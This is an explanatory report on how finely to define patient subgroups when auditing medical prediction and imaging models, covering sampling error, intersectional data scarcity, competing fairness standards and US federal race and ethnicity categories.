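# How finely to define patient groups in medical AI: fairness, accuracy and scarce data

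## Patient subgroups and the trade-off in defining them

A patient subgroup, or group, is a set of patients who share one or more recorded traits, such as sex, age, ethnicity or type of health insurance. Hospitals and software developers evaluate a medical AI system on each group separately to find out whether it works equally well for all of them. The results depend on how they define the groups. A broad category such as "Asian" combines Korean, Indian and Chinese patients into one performance figure. Finer categories give a figure for each population, but each figure is based on fewer patients, sometimes only a handful.

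### How developers train and test a model

Many of these systems are clinical prediction models. Such a model uses a patient's details, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer an event such as death or transfer to intensive care. Developers train the model on records of past patients whose outcomes they know, adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions fit those outcomes. An image classifier usually works the same way, with an X-ray or scan as the input and a finding such as a collapsed lung as the outcome.

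A model can also fit chance patterns in its training patients that will not recur in others. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it makes the model look better on the training patients than it will be on new ones. Developers therefore need to test the model on patients who were not used to train it. For example, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) took a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, developed from the records of 2,188 patients, 135 of whom died, and applied it without changes to 38,642 other patients.

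How well the heart-attack model performed depends on the measure used. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. If 50 patients die and the model had flagged 40 of them, its sensitivity is 80% and its false negative rate is 20%. Both figures change with the risk threshold for flagging a patient. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. The heart-attack model scored 0.81, so it ranked about 81 of every 100 such pairs correctly. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the outcome.

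All these figures come from the patients in the test, and another set of patients from the same hospitals would have given slightly different ones. Sampling error is the difference between an estimate and the truth that arises because only some patients were observed. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% will on average flag 32 of 40 patients who go on to die, but in any one test it could easily flag 28 or 36. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that shows how far sampling error could plausibly have moved it. For 32 flagged out of 40, the 95% interval runs from roughly 65% to 90%; for 320 out of 400, it runs from 76% to 84%. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of deaths rather than the total number of patients. An auditor can therefore learn a good deal about false alarms from a group of 2,000 patients with six deaths, but very little about missed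 deaths.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed how sampling error affects a model's measured performance. From the records of 20,207 trauma patients, they drew hundreds of samples of various sizes, trained a model on 70% of each sample and tested it on the other 30%. With samples of 200, which left 60 patients for testing, the AUROC varied widely from one sample to the next, even though they drew every sample from the same population and developed every model the same way. In very large samples, the variation almost disappeared.

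### What one overall figure can conceal

An overall performance figure is an average weighted toward large groups. Suppose a model correctly predicts 80% of deaths in a group that accounts for 95% of all deaths, but only 40% in the group that accounts for the rest. Its overall sensitivity is 78%, which doesn't reveal that sensitivity is half as high in the smaller group.

Calibration errors in different groups can cancel out. If a model gives every patient a 10% risk, but the event happens to 5% of one half and 15% of the other, the predicted and observed totals match exactly. The heart-attack model has a mild form of this problem. Overall, 1.01 deaths occurred for each one it predicted, but it overestimated the risk for patients to whom it gave more than a 20% chance of dying.

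The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a model's performance for each group as well as overall. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model that predicts death in intensive care. The model's AUROC was 0.89 over the whole test set and slightly lower, 0.86, for Black patients. The area under the precision-recall curve, which also takes account of how many of the flagged patients actually die, fell further, from 0.61 overall to 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. Part of that drop is expected, because this measure tends to be lower where deaths are rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died compared with 13% of all patients. Still, the model performed better for White than for Black patients, and that difference was statistically significant. The gaps between men and women, between Hispanic and White patients, and between White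 and Asian patients could have been due to chance.

The same concern applies to image models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a chest X-ray model trained on images paired with radiologists' reports. On a test set of 666 images, its AUROC for three findings was between 0.917 and 0.938, as good as or better than that of the radiologists who read the same images. But the rate at which it missed disease varied more between patient groups than the radiologists' rate did. This comparison calls for some caution, because the test set would include only about 36 X-rays from Black patients if they made up the same share of it as of the full collection (about 5%).

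The team's results from a much larger collection are more reliable. In that collection, the model wrongly labelled women aged 18 to 40 as healthy about 20 percentage points more often than women over 80, with more than 25,000 images in each group. It also missed disease more often in Black patients, and even more often in Black women.

An average over diagnoses can mislead, just as an average over patients can. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five models on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The most accurate, MedGemma, answered 70% correctly. It detected 95% of cases of atelectasis, a lung condition, but only 38% of collapsed lungs.

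### How fast the groups multiply

These are all reasons to look at narrower groups and at combinations of traits, but the number of combinations grows quickly as traits are added. A group defined by two or more traits, such as Black women over 65, is an intersectional group. In a table of all the combinations, each one is a cell. With *n* traits that take two values each, there are 2ⁿ cells, and most traits take more than two values. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example with three two-valued traits, one three-valued trait, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2,592 cells without including age.

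Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, sorted 418,000 emergency visits at one hospital into 26 ethnic groups. About 6% of the visits were followed by death in hospital, or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Suppose an auditor also wants to separate two sexes, four age bands and three types of insurance, which makes 624 groups. If the visits spread evenly, each group would have about 670 visits and an average of about 40 deaths or transfers.

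| Traits combined | Cells | Visits per cell | Events per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 418,000 | 25,080 |
| Sex | 2 | 209,000 | 12,540 |
| Sex and age | 8 | 52,250 | 3,135 |
| Sex, age and ethnicity | 208 | about 2,010 | about 121 |
| Sex, age, ethnicity and insurance | 624 | about 670 | about 40 |

Splitting patients by four ordinary traits reduces 25,000 events to 40 per cell. If the developers set aside a fifth of the visits for testing, 8 of those 40 events are available to measure sensitivity.

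In fact, visits are not spread evenly across the 26 groups. The largest group, White patients who gave no further detail, made 224,969 visits, while Korean patients made 774. If each group's visits were divided equally among the 24 combinations of sex, age and insurance, with the same 6% event rate, each combination would have about 560 events for the White group and about two for the Korean group. With two events, the measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

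*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) used 4,400 hospital stays to evaluate a model that predicts death in intensive care. It divided the stays into 30 cells by five ethnic categories, two genders and three insurance types. The cells ranged from 9 to 817 patients, with a median of 45.5. Deaths per cell ranged from 1 to 101, with a median of 5, and 13 cells had fewer than five deaths.

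Their figures for Black patients show both sides of the trade-off. Sensitivity was 80.5% for the group overall, but 94.4% among Black women with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, and 40.0% among Black women in the "other insurance" category. The overall figure hid this large gap, but the subgroups are small. The model flagged 17 of 18 deaths among the women with Medicare (95% confidence interval about 74% to 99%) and two of five among those with other insurance (about 12% to 77%), and the intervals overlap slightly. The model may be failing the second group badly, or it may have missed three patients by chance, and these data cannot settle which.

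Sensitivity varied less among the larger cells in the same audit. The four largest cells of White patients, with 41 to 101 deaths each, had sensitivities between 68% and 78%. The overall figure for White patients, 75%, was therefore a reasonable guide to each of these cells, to within seven percentage points.

Even a large dataset can be too small to reliably detect differences between models within narrowly defined patient groups. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) used more than 250,000 intensive-care admissions to test in which groups two models differed in AUROC. Statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, was adequate for 75.0% of groups defined by one trait, 31.3% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. Adu Bonsu had excluded two-trait groups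 with fewer than 50 training patients, so the share with adequate power would be even lower among all possible two-trait groups.

Small groups produce false alarms as well as missed problems. In Adu Bonsu's simulations of groups of 25 patients, the method signalled a difference between the models 60.6% of the time when there was none. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 624 cells at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 31 to look abnormal even if the model treats everyone alike.

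Data can be scarce even for broad patient groups. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) reports that the entire category "Asian" in one large intensive-care database comprises 522 records and 49 deaths. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports that in a collection of heart ultrasounds, every racial group except White patients was too small for a statistically significant result. Among 112,120 chest X-rays, Kale and Bajwa found only five that showed pneumonia in men aged 80 or over. They dropped pneumonia from their comparison and merged everyone over 60 into one age band, which solved the problem of small counts but left them with no separate result for the oldest patients.

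A model can also do worse on a small group because it has had fewer examples to learn from. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a classifier did best on patients aged 40 to 64 in all three collections tested, and less well on the younger and older patients who were rarer in its training data. But group size does not fully explain these differences. In the intensive-care data of Roller and colleagues, Black patients made up 9% of the records and Asian patients 2%, yet the model did worse for Black patients than for Asian patients.

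For a 70-year-old Korean woman whose hospital uses such a model, the figure for Asian patients may be precise, but most of the people behind it are not Korean, and many are men or decades younger. The figure for older Korean women describes people like her but could be wrong by 40 percentage points. Which figure is more useful to her depends on how much the merged populations differ. If the model works equally well for all of them, the broad figure applies to her and is more precise because it draws on more patients. If it does not, the broad figure may be wrong for her despite its narrow confidence interval.

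### Three uses of groups

Patient groups play three roles in a model's development and use, and categories that suit one role may be wrong for another.

One use of patient subgroups is to measure a model's performance. Roller and colleagues trained their model once, then filtered the fixed test set by age, sex or ethnicity and recalculated the results for each group. This doesn't change the model, and only the test records need to include the trait. If a group is too small, the result is imprecise, but this does no harm as long as the auditor reports how imprecise it is.

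Another use of the trait is in making predictions, as an input alongside others such as blood pressure. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares two models of colorectal cancer risk, one with race as an input and one without. The model without race underestimated the risk of Black participants. Adding race improved the AUROC among them and raised their share of the predicted high-risk group, which could widen their access to screening. This use requires knowing the trait for each new patient at the time of care, and any error caused by having few patients in a group directly affects individual risk estimates.

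Developers also have to choose groups when they mitigate bias, which means changing a model's data or training so that it performs better for disadvantaged groups. Noman and colleagues reduced each of their 30 cells in the training data to the size of the smallest, then retrained the last part of the model on this balanced set. The false positive rate, which is the share of survivors whom the model wrongly flagged, fell from about 31% to 23% for Medicare patients and from about 23% to 18% for those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Sensitivity stayed at around 80% or higher in both groups.

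Unlike measurement, balancing loses data when categories are fine, because every cell must be cut to the size of the smallest one. If the smallest of the 30 cells had held 30 stays, the balanced set would have kept 900 of the 17,883 stays in the training data. Balancing by outcome as well, so that each cell had equal numbers of deaths and survivors, would have split the 30 cells into as many as 60.

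A hospital can define patient groups differently when balancing training data, choosing model inputs and auditing the model. For example, an auditor can compare a model's performance across 26 ethnic groups even if the model doesn't take ethnicity as an input and its developers balanced the training data only by sex.

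## Decide what the subgroup comparison is for

An auditor who compares groups may want to know whether a model works equally well for all of them, whether it works as well as it could for each, whether a new version has made any of them worse off, or whether using it will narrow differences in health between them. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, and some of the tests need much larger groups than others. Researchers disagree about which aim should come first.

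### The dispute over accuracy and fairness

In January 2025, Sabuncu, Wang and Nguyen called for "a focus on accuracy, not fairness" in medical diagnostics in *NEJM AI*. They argue that a diagnostic model should be as accurate as possible within each subpopulation and should use group identity wherever this helps. They consider fairness a matter for screening and resource allocation.

Suppose a model finds 90% of cancers in men and 80% in women, because the cancer is harder to see on women's scans. On the accuracy view, the developers should raise both detection rates as far as they can. Making the model worse for men to close any remaining gap would not help any woman.

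Tan and Benos (2025), in *Addressing Intersectionality, Explainability, and Ethics in AI-Driven Diagnostics*, reply that Sabuncu and colleagues never specify how to draw the groups. They point out that race is a social construct and that African populations are more genetically diverse than those of other continents, so a model that treats "Black" as one category may be wrong for many people in it. They make the same complaint about "Asian". They concede that finer groups might improve accuracy, but say they would also worsen data scarcity and strain resources. They also raise privacy objections.

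The objection about undefined groups is a good one, because a developer can't maximise accuracy "within each subpopulation" without a list of subpopulations. The choice of list can also change whether a model appears to need fixing. A developer who uses the category "Asian" may not notice that a model does badly for Korean patients.

"Accuracy" needs defining as well. About 6% of the emergency visits that Movva and colleagues studied ended in death or a rapid transfer to intensive care, so a model that flagged nobody would be right about 94% of the time. To say which of two models is better for a group, someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more case.

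The accuracy view suggests a stopping rule for training, which is to keep dividing patients as long as this improves predictions for new patients in the narrower groups. But developers soon run out of the data they need to apply it. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups*, also aim to do the best for each group, but they criticise earlier attempts to train a separate model for each one, because such models need a lot of data from every group and work poorly for combinations such as age, sex and skin type. The rule also doesn't settle which groups an auditor should report on.

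In their reply, Tan and Benos object that broad labels hide diversity and fine ones lack data. Both points are true, but together they show only that every grouping has a drawback. The fairness measures they recommend for intersectional groups require narrower groups, which makes the shortage of data worse. They also recommend collecting more diverse data and recording factors such as diet and pollution. More data would let an auditor divide patients further, but Tan and Benos give no rule for when to stop.

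Their argument about race also depends on what the label is for. If "Black" is a poor guide to genetics, that is a reason not to use it as a stand-in for genetics. But race may still be the right category for checking whether a model has learned from unequal treatment, if it is a social category that affects how hospitals treat people.

### Parity and levelling down

Parity means that a chosen performance measure is equal across groups. One common version, equalised odds, requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

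Parity concerns only the difference between groups, so a developer can achieve it by making the model worse for the better-served group, which is called levelling down. Suppose 200 people in group A and 50 in group B have a disease, and a hospital can choose between its current model and three alternatives with similar numbers of false alarms.

| Model | Cases found in A (of 200) | Cases found in B (of 50) | Gap in sensitivity | Total found |
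|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 180 (90%) | 35 (70%) | 20 points | 215 |
| Levelled down | 140 (70%) | 35 (70%) | none | 175 |
| Better for both | 188 (94%) | 36 (72%) | 22 points | 224 |
| Shifted toward B | 172 (86%) | 40 (80%) | 6 points | 212 |

If parity is the only criterion, the hospital should choose the levelled-down model, even though it misses 40 more people in group A and finds no more in group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many current fairness measures have this effect. They propose levelling up instead, which means setting a minimum rate that the model must reach in every group. With a minimum sensitivity of 75%, only the model shifted toward B would pass.

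That model is also the choice under minimax fairness, which aims for the best possible result in the worst-served group. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) asked whether this would be a better goal in medicine than eliminating the gap. Minimax fairness avoids levelling down that helps no one, but it can still impose losses, as in the example, where group A loses eight diagnoses and group B gains five.

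Gaps between groups may still matter. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, argue that equal rates of missed disease are desirable even when the disease is rarer in one group. If a model misses a larger share of disease in Black patients because fewer of them have it, those patients are still at a disadvantage. This is a strong reason to detect more of their disease, but it doesn't justify detecting less in other groups.

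They also note that several kinds of parity can't hold at once. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. If 200 people in one group have the disease, the model flags 160 of them and 80 healthy people, so a third of its alarms are false. If only 50 people in the other group have it, the model flags 40 of them and 95 healthy people, so 70% of its alarms are false. Unless the model is perfect, equal error rates make a positive result less reliable in the group where the disease is less common. An auditor who wants parity therefore has to say which measure should be equal, and why.

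A gap between groups is perhaps most useful as a reason to investigate. It may come from too few training examples or unreliable diagnoses in the records, which developers can try to fix. It may also come from a disease that is harder to detect in some patients. *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* (2023) argues that some differences between groups have a clinical justification and aren't evidence of bias.

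### Positive-sum fairness

Levelling down is easier to spot if the auditor compares the model's performance on each group before and after a change to the model. Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024) propose this comparison in *Positive-Sum Fairness*, and they accept a wider gap between groups as long as the change makes no group worse off.

For each group, the auditor subtracts the old model's score from the new model's score. The aim is to make the overall gain large and the smallest gain in any group as large as possible. In the strict version, neither the overall gain nor the smallest group gain may be negative. In the table above, only the "better for both" model improves on the current one by this standard, although it has the widest gap between groups.

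Belhadj and colleagues tried the idea on chest X-rays, using 237,972 images for training and 3,403 for testing. They compared a baseline model with three others: one given the patient's race as an input, one trained to predict race as well as disease, and one trained to discard information about race. They measured AUROC for four findings in five racial groups.

The model that received race information had a better overall AUROC than the baseline, but also a wider gap between groups. For lung lesions, every group's AUROC rose, so the wider gap was harmless by the positive-sum standard. The model that discarded race information narrowed the gap for lung lesions, so an auditor who looked only at gaps would have preferred it, even though its AUROC fell in at least one group.

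What positive-sum fairness allows depends on how the current model performs. Even if that model serves group B badly because developers neglected the group, the standard doesn't allow performance for group A to fall. It therefore rules out the model shifted toward B, which would raise B's sensitivity by ten percentage points but lower A's by four. Belhadj and colleagues acknowledge that their standard could favour larger or better-represented groups and recommend using it alongside other measures.

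Fine groups create another difficulty, because the rule depends on the group with the worst result, and in small groups that result may be due to chance. Suppose a new model is truly better in every group by one standard error (the typical size of the sampling error). Each group then has a 16% chance of appearing worse off. The chance that at least one group appears worse off is 58% with five separate groups and 99% with 26. An auditor who applied the strict rule to 26 groups without allowing for sampling error would reject almost every such improvement. But with a handful of broad groups, an overall gain for Asian patients could hide a real loss for Korean patients.

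Belhadj and colleagues left out any group with fewer than five patients who had the finding or fewer than five who did not. This avoids very poor estimates, but a conclusion that "no group was harmed" then covers only the groups that remained.

### Subgroup net benefit

A model's benefit depends on how common the disease is, how well the treatment works and how much harm a false alarm causes. Sensitivity and AUROC don't measure that benefit. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) combines the three factors into one number for each group.

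The risk threshold for treatment determines how much a needless treatment counts relative to a useful one. If a doctor is willing to treat anyone with at least a 15% risk of diabetes, then at exactly 15% the expected benefit of treating equals the expected harm. For every 100 people at that risk, treatment benefits 15 and needlessly burdens 85. One needless treatment therefore counts as 15/85, or about 0.18, of one useful treatment. For any threshold *t*, the weight is *t*/(1 − *t*).

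Ordinary net benefit is the number of true positives (TP, patients with the outcome whom the model flags) minus the weighted number of false positives (FP, flagged patients without it), divided by the number of patients, *N*. This works for comparing models within one group, but not for comparing groups. If nobody receives treatment, the net benefit is zero in every group, even if one group has three times as much disease as another. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore add the share of people who would stay free of the outcome anyway:

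sNB = 1 − π + (λ/*N*) × [TP − FP × *t*/(1 − *t*)]

Here π is the share of the group that has or will develop the outcome, and λ is the effectiveness of treatment, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully prevents the harm). A group scores 1 if nobody suffers from the outcome, and 0 if everyone does and nobody receives treatment.

The team applied the formula to 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large research database. They predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years and assumed that people above the 15% threshold would join a lifestyle programme that cuts the risk by 58%. They expressed the scores per 10,000 people.

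| Group | Score with no programme | Score with a model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The Asian score without a programme means that about 620 of every 10,000 Asian participants developed diabetes. For example, a model could produce the gain of 55 by flagging 250 of them along with 880 people who would not have developed it. The calculation is 250 − 880 × 0.176, which is about 95, and 58% of that is 55.

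All four groups gained, and the gap between the White and Asian groups shrank by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). A model that left out ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian group, which lowered that group's score by 32 points. The team also considered giving the programme to a random 5% of people. That also narrowed the gap, but only because needless treatment harmed both groups, which is another case of levelling down.

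The smaller gap doesn't mean that the model is more accurate for Asian patients. Even with identical error rates in every group, a model would do more good in groups with more disease to prevent. Most of the health gap also remained, since the reduction of 48 was only about 11% of the original 421. A hospital can equalize error rates across groups and still make little progress toward equal health.

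The overall score is the average of the group scores, weighted by group size. So when treatment isn't rationed, the hospital can get the best overall score by picking the best model for each group. In the two-group example, it could use the "better for both" model in group A and the model shifted toward B in group B, and find 228 cases, more than any single model would. This supports Sabuncu and colleagues' position, if the hospital can reliably tell which model is best for each group.

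This changes when scans are rationed. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined a lung cancer model that would send about 5% of people for a scan, and asked what would happen if only 3% could have one. Among the efficient ways to allocate the scans, the overall score varied by just 0.8 per 10,000, but the score of the most deprived fifth of the population varied by 4.2. The hospital could help that fifth considerably while reducing the overall score only slightly, but other people would lose scans.

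Sabuncu and colleagues can reply that this is screening, where they agree fairness matters. But diagnosis and allocation are not always clearly separate in practice. A diagnostic model also allocates care when its results are used to decide who gets one of ten specialist appointments.

Subgroup net benefit also depends on the assumed threshold and treatment effect. If the lifestyle programme works less well in one group, a single value of λ will overstate that group's gain. The formula allows a different value for each group, but setting those values requires evidence about treatment effects in each group, which may be even scarcer than evidence about the model.

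### Which groups count

All of these standards need a list of groups. The obvious list, with one group for each sex and one for each ethnicity, can miss serious problems. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) describes a system that disadvantages lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women, even though it gives positive decisions at equal rates to men and women, and to lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. Suppose there are 100 people in each of the four combinations of sex and skin tone. If the rate is 30% for lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women and 70% for the other two groups, it is 50% for men, women, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

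One response is to require fairness for every combination of traits, which takes a lot of data. Each additional two-valued trait doubles the number of combinations, so a hospital needs twice as much data to keep the same precision. Some combinations also contain very few people anywhere, and collecting more data won't change that.

Himmelreich and colleagues distinguish achieving fairness for intersectional groups from verifying it. Verification is hard because the groups are small, and it also raises moral and methodological questions. They sketch a solution based on simple hypothesis tests.

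Any such test needs a starting presumption, and in a small group that presumption can decide the result. Noman and colleagues' model flagged two of five deaths among Black women with "other" insurance. If a hospital requires 80% sensitivity and presumes that the model meets it, the model narrowly passes, because a model with exactly 80% sensitivity would flag two or fewer of five deaths about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. If the hospital instead presumes that the model falls short until the data show otherwise, even five out of five would not be enough, because a model with 80% sensitivity would do that well about a third of the time. The model would have to flag 14 out of 14. Presuming that the model meets the standard gives small groups little protection, while presuming that it falls short would block almost any model, and choosing between them is a moral decision about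 who should bear the risk of error.

The other moral question is which combinations deserve a test. An arbitrary group, such as patients born on even-numbered days, doesn't need a separate audit. A natural explanation is that groups matter when their members already face disadvantage, because a model's errors would add to existing harm. Tan and Benos give the example of a low-income Black woman, for whom racial, economic and gender inequities combine. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend concentrating on groups with known historical health inequalities, including groups defined by several traits. *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* gives more weight to medical relevance and calls for a clear clinical motivation for each trait.

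Neither criterion is complete. Health inequalities are known only where someone recorded the relevant trait, so a list based on history tends to miss people whom earlier researchers also missed. A clinical criterion could leave out type of insurance, which has no biological effect on a disease but may affect how early doctors diagnose it. A missed cancer is also just as bad for a patient whose group has no history of disadvantage. These criteria are therefore better for deciding which groups to examine first than for deciding which patients matter.

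### How the aim changes the size of the groups

Suppose a model's sensitivity is about 80%, and an auditor wants a margin of error of eight percentage points at 95% confidence. The type of comparison determines how many patients with the outcome each group must include. The last column below shows how many equal groups the roughly 25,000 events in Movva and colleagues' emergency data could fill.

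| Comparison | Events needed per group | Number of equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| One group with another (parity) | 192 | 130 |
| One group with a fixed minimum | 96 | 261 |
| New model with old on the same patients (positive-sum) | 58 | 432 |

Testing for parity needs the most events because both groups' figures contain sampling error, whereas a fixed minimum has none. Comparing two models on the same patients needs the fewest events here because only the patients on whom the models disagree affect the result. The figure of 58 assumes that the new model finds 8% of cases that the old one missed and misses 2% that the old one found. If the models disagreed more often, the auditor would need more events. Real groups are far from equal in size, so the numbers of usable groups would be much lower in practice.

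If the goal is to maximise accuracy, each group needs enough patients to train on as well as to test. Developers also have less reason to split a category if one model already predicts equally well for everyone in it. An auditor looking for hidden harm can't assume it does, and may need to examine Korean patients separately even if the developers had no reason to train on them separately.

For health equity, the important differences may be small in absolute terms, which favours broader groups. The diabetes study had about 10,000 Asian participants. If the researchers had divided them into five equal groups, each with the same true result, the confidence interval for how much each group's gap with White participants narrowed would have been about 2.2 times as wide, roughly 10 to 86 instead of 32 to 66. With ten groups, the interval would have included zero, so the researchers could not have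 told whether the programme narrowed the gap for any one group.

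## Choose which categories to record and use

An auditor can compare only the groups that a hospital's records distinguish, and researchers mostly use the labels already recorded. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI from 2020 to 2024. Researchers grouped patients by sex in 67% of the studies, by race or ethnicity in 64% and by age in 36%. Only 8% of the studies used type of insurance, 7% used income and 7% used education. None used disability or how well patients spoke English.

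Studies that group patients by race may define the groups differently. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a finding that 60 papers from one conference used 14 different sets of racial categories, none of which matched the US census. They also cite evidence that a small change in definitions can double the measured gap between groups.

### What each category measures

| Category | What it measures | What it misses |
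|---|---|---|
| Self-identified race | The broad social group a patient identifies with | Differences within the group, and how other people see the patient |
| Detailed ethnicity or country of origin | A narrower community, often with a common diet, language or migration history | Differences between recent migrants and people whose families came generations ago |
| Genetic ancestry | Which reference populations a patient's DNA most resembles | Living conditions and treatment by other people |
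| Skin tone | Colour, which affects photographs and light-based sensors | Most other influences on health |
| Language | Whether a patient can follow conversations and written instructions | Reading ability and medical knowledge |
| Income | Ability to pay for medicines, housing and time off work | Savings, debts and past poverty |
| Clinical traits | The state of the body and current treatment, such as dialysis | Conditions that no doctor has diagnosed |

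These categories overlap, so researchers often use one as a stand-in for another. Research on pulse oximeters, for example, has used race as a stand-in for skin color. These devices estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a fingertip, and melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs some of that light. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding and colleagues checked oximeter readings against blood tests. When the oximeter showed an acceptable 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

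Comparing patients by race revealed the problem, but race is a rough measure of skin colour. A comparison of Black and White patients averages the results of lighter- and darker-skinned Black patients, and it leaves out dark-skinned patients from southern India. A hospital would be better able to tell whose readings to distrust if it recorded skin tone.

### Race, ancestry and social conditions

Race is a poor stand-in for genetic ancestry. Tan and Benos point out that a small set of genes shapes the traits people associate with race, such as skin colour and hair texture, and that these traits don't correspond to deeper genetic variation. Most human genetic variation, usually estimated at roughly 85% to 95%, is between people within the same population.

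Even when a gene variant affects treatment, a broad label can be a poor guide to who carries it. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine can cause a life-threatening skin reaction in people with a particular variant of the HLA-B gene. More than 10% of people in parts of Southeast Asia carry the variant, compared with fewer than 1% in Japan and Korea. The label "Asian" is therefore a poor guide to a patient's risk. "Korean" is more informative, but a genetic test is more informative than either label.

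Official racial categories also change while people's genes stay the same. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the categories for federal data. According to the Congressional Research Service, OMB's 1977 list had four races, and officials were to classify people of mixed race by how their community saw them. OMB (2024) moved people of Middle Eastern and North African origin out of the White category and into their own, so a Lebanese American's category could change. OMB calls the categories "socio-political constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race genetically.

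Race can still be a useful guide to how people live and how institutions treat them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs to measure how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. The team estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Unequal spending caused the problem, so genetic ancestry could not have explained it.

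However, self-identified race may not be the best measure for studying unequal treatment, because a receptionist or doctor responds to the race they perceive, which can differ from the one the patient would choose. Some people who commented on OMB's proposals argued that race recorded by an observer measures something different and may suit studies of discrimination.

Race is an imperfect guide to social conditions too. A Nigerian-born surgeon and an uninsured Haitian cleaner may both appear in the records as Black. If an auditor finds a gap between Black and White patients, it helps to compare patients with the same insurance. If the gap nearly disappears, insurance is probably part of the cause, and the hospital can investigate it. The overall gap still harms Black patients, so the auditor should report both results.

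### The US federal standard

The US categories come from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 (SPD 15), which OMB issued in 1977 and revised in 1997 and 2024. It governs federal data, including the civil rights reports that agencies collect from private organisations, so it influences hospital records even where it doesn't bind them.

The 2024 version has seven minimum categories: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African. By default, agencies must also collect more detail. Six of the seven categories have six named subgroups each, and American Indian and Alaska Native respondents write in their own answer. The named Asian subgroups are Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese, so a Hmong or Pakistani patient has to choose "another group" or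 write in an answer.

OMB chose the subgroups that were largest in the 2020 census because small samples are often the main obstacle to publishing results. This choice makes the data more useful overall, but it favours groups that are already easier to study. Agencies can ask to use other subgroups that can be combined into the minimum categories. They can also ask for an exemption if the burden or privacy risk outweighs the benefit.

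Patients can choose more than one category, so an auditor must decide where to count those who do. Suppose 40 patients in a dataset choose only Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and another 60 choose it along with Asian or White. The Pacific Islander group has 40 patients if the auditor puts everyone with several answers into a "multiracial" group, and 100 if the auditor counts everyone who chose the category. OMB permits both methods but says agencies should not use the multiracial method alone, because it can remove more than half of the people in some categories. Counting everyone who chose a category makes the groups overlap, so a comparison of Pacific Islander and Asian patients would count some people in both groups.

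As of late 2026, the 2024 standard is still in force, but its future is uncertain. OMB (2025) extended the timetable but stated that the revisions "continue to be in effect". Ten weeks later, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that officials were considering not using the new categories. OMB (2026) then gave agencies until March 2027 to submit plans for adopting the categories. According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), agencies now have until 28 September 2029 to comply, six months after the original deadline. Some agencies have already changed their surveys, but in May 2026 the Census Bureau stopped its plan to revise its largest survey in 2027.

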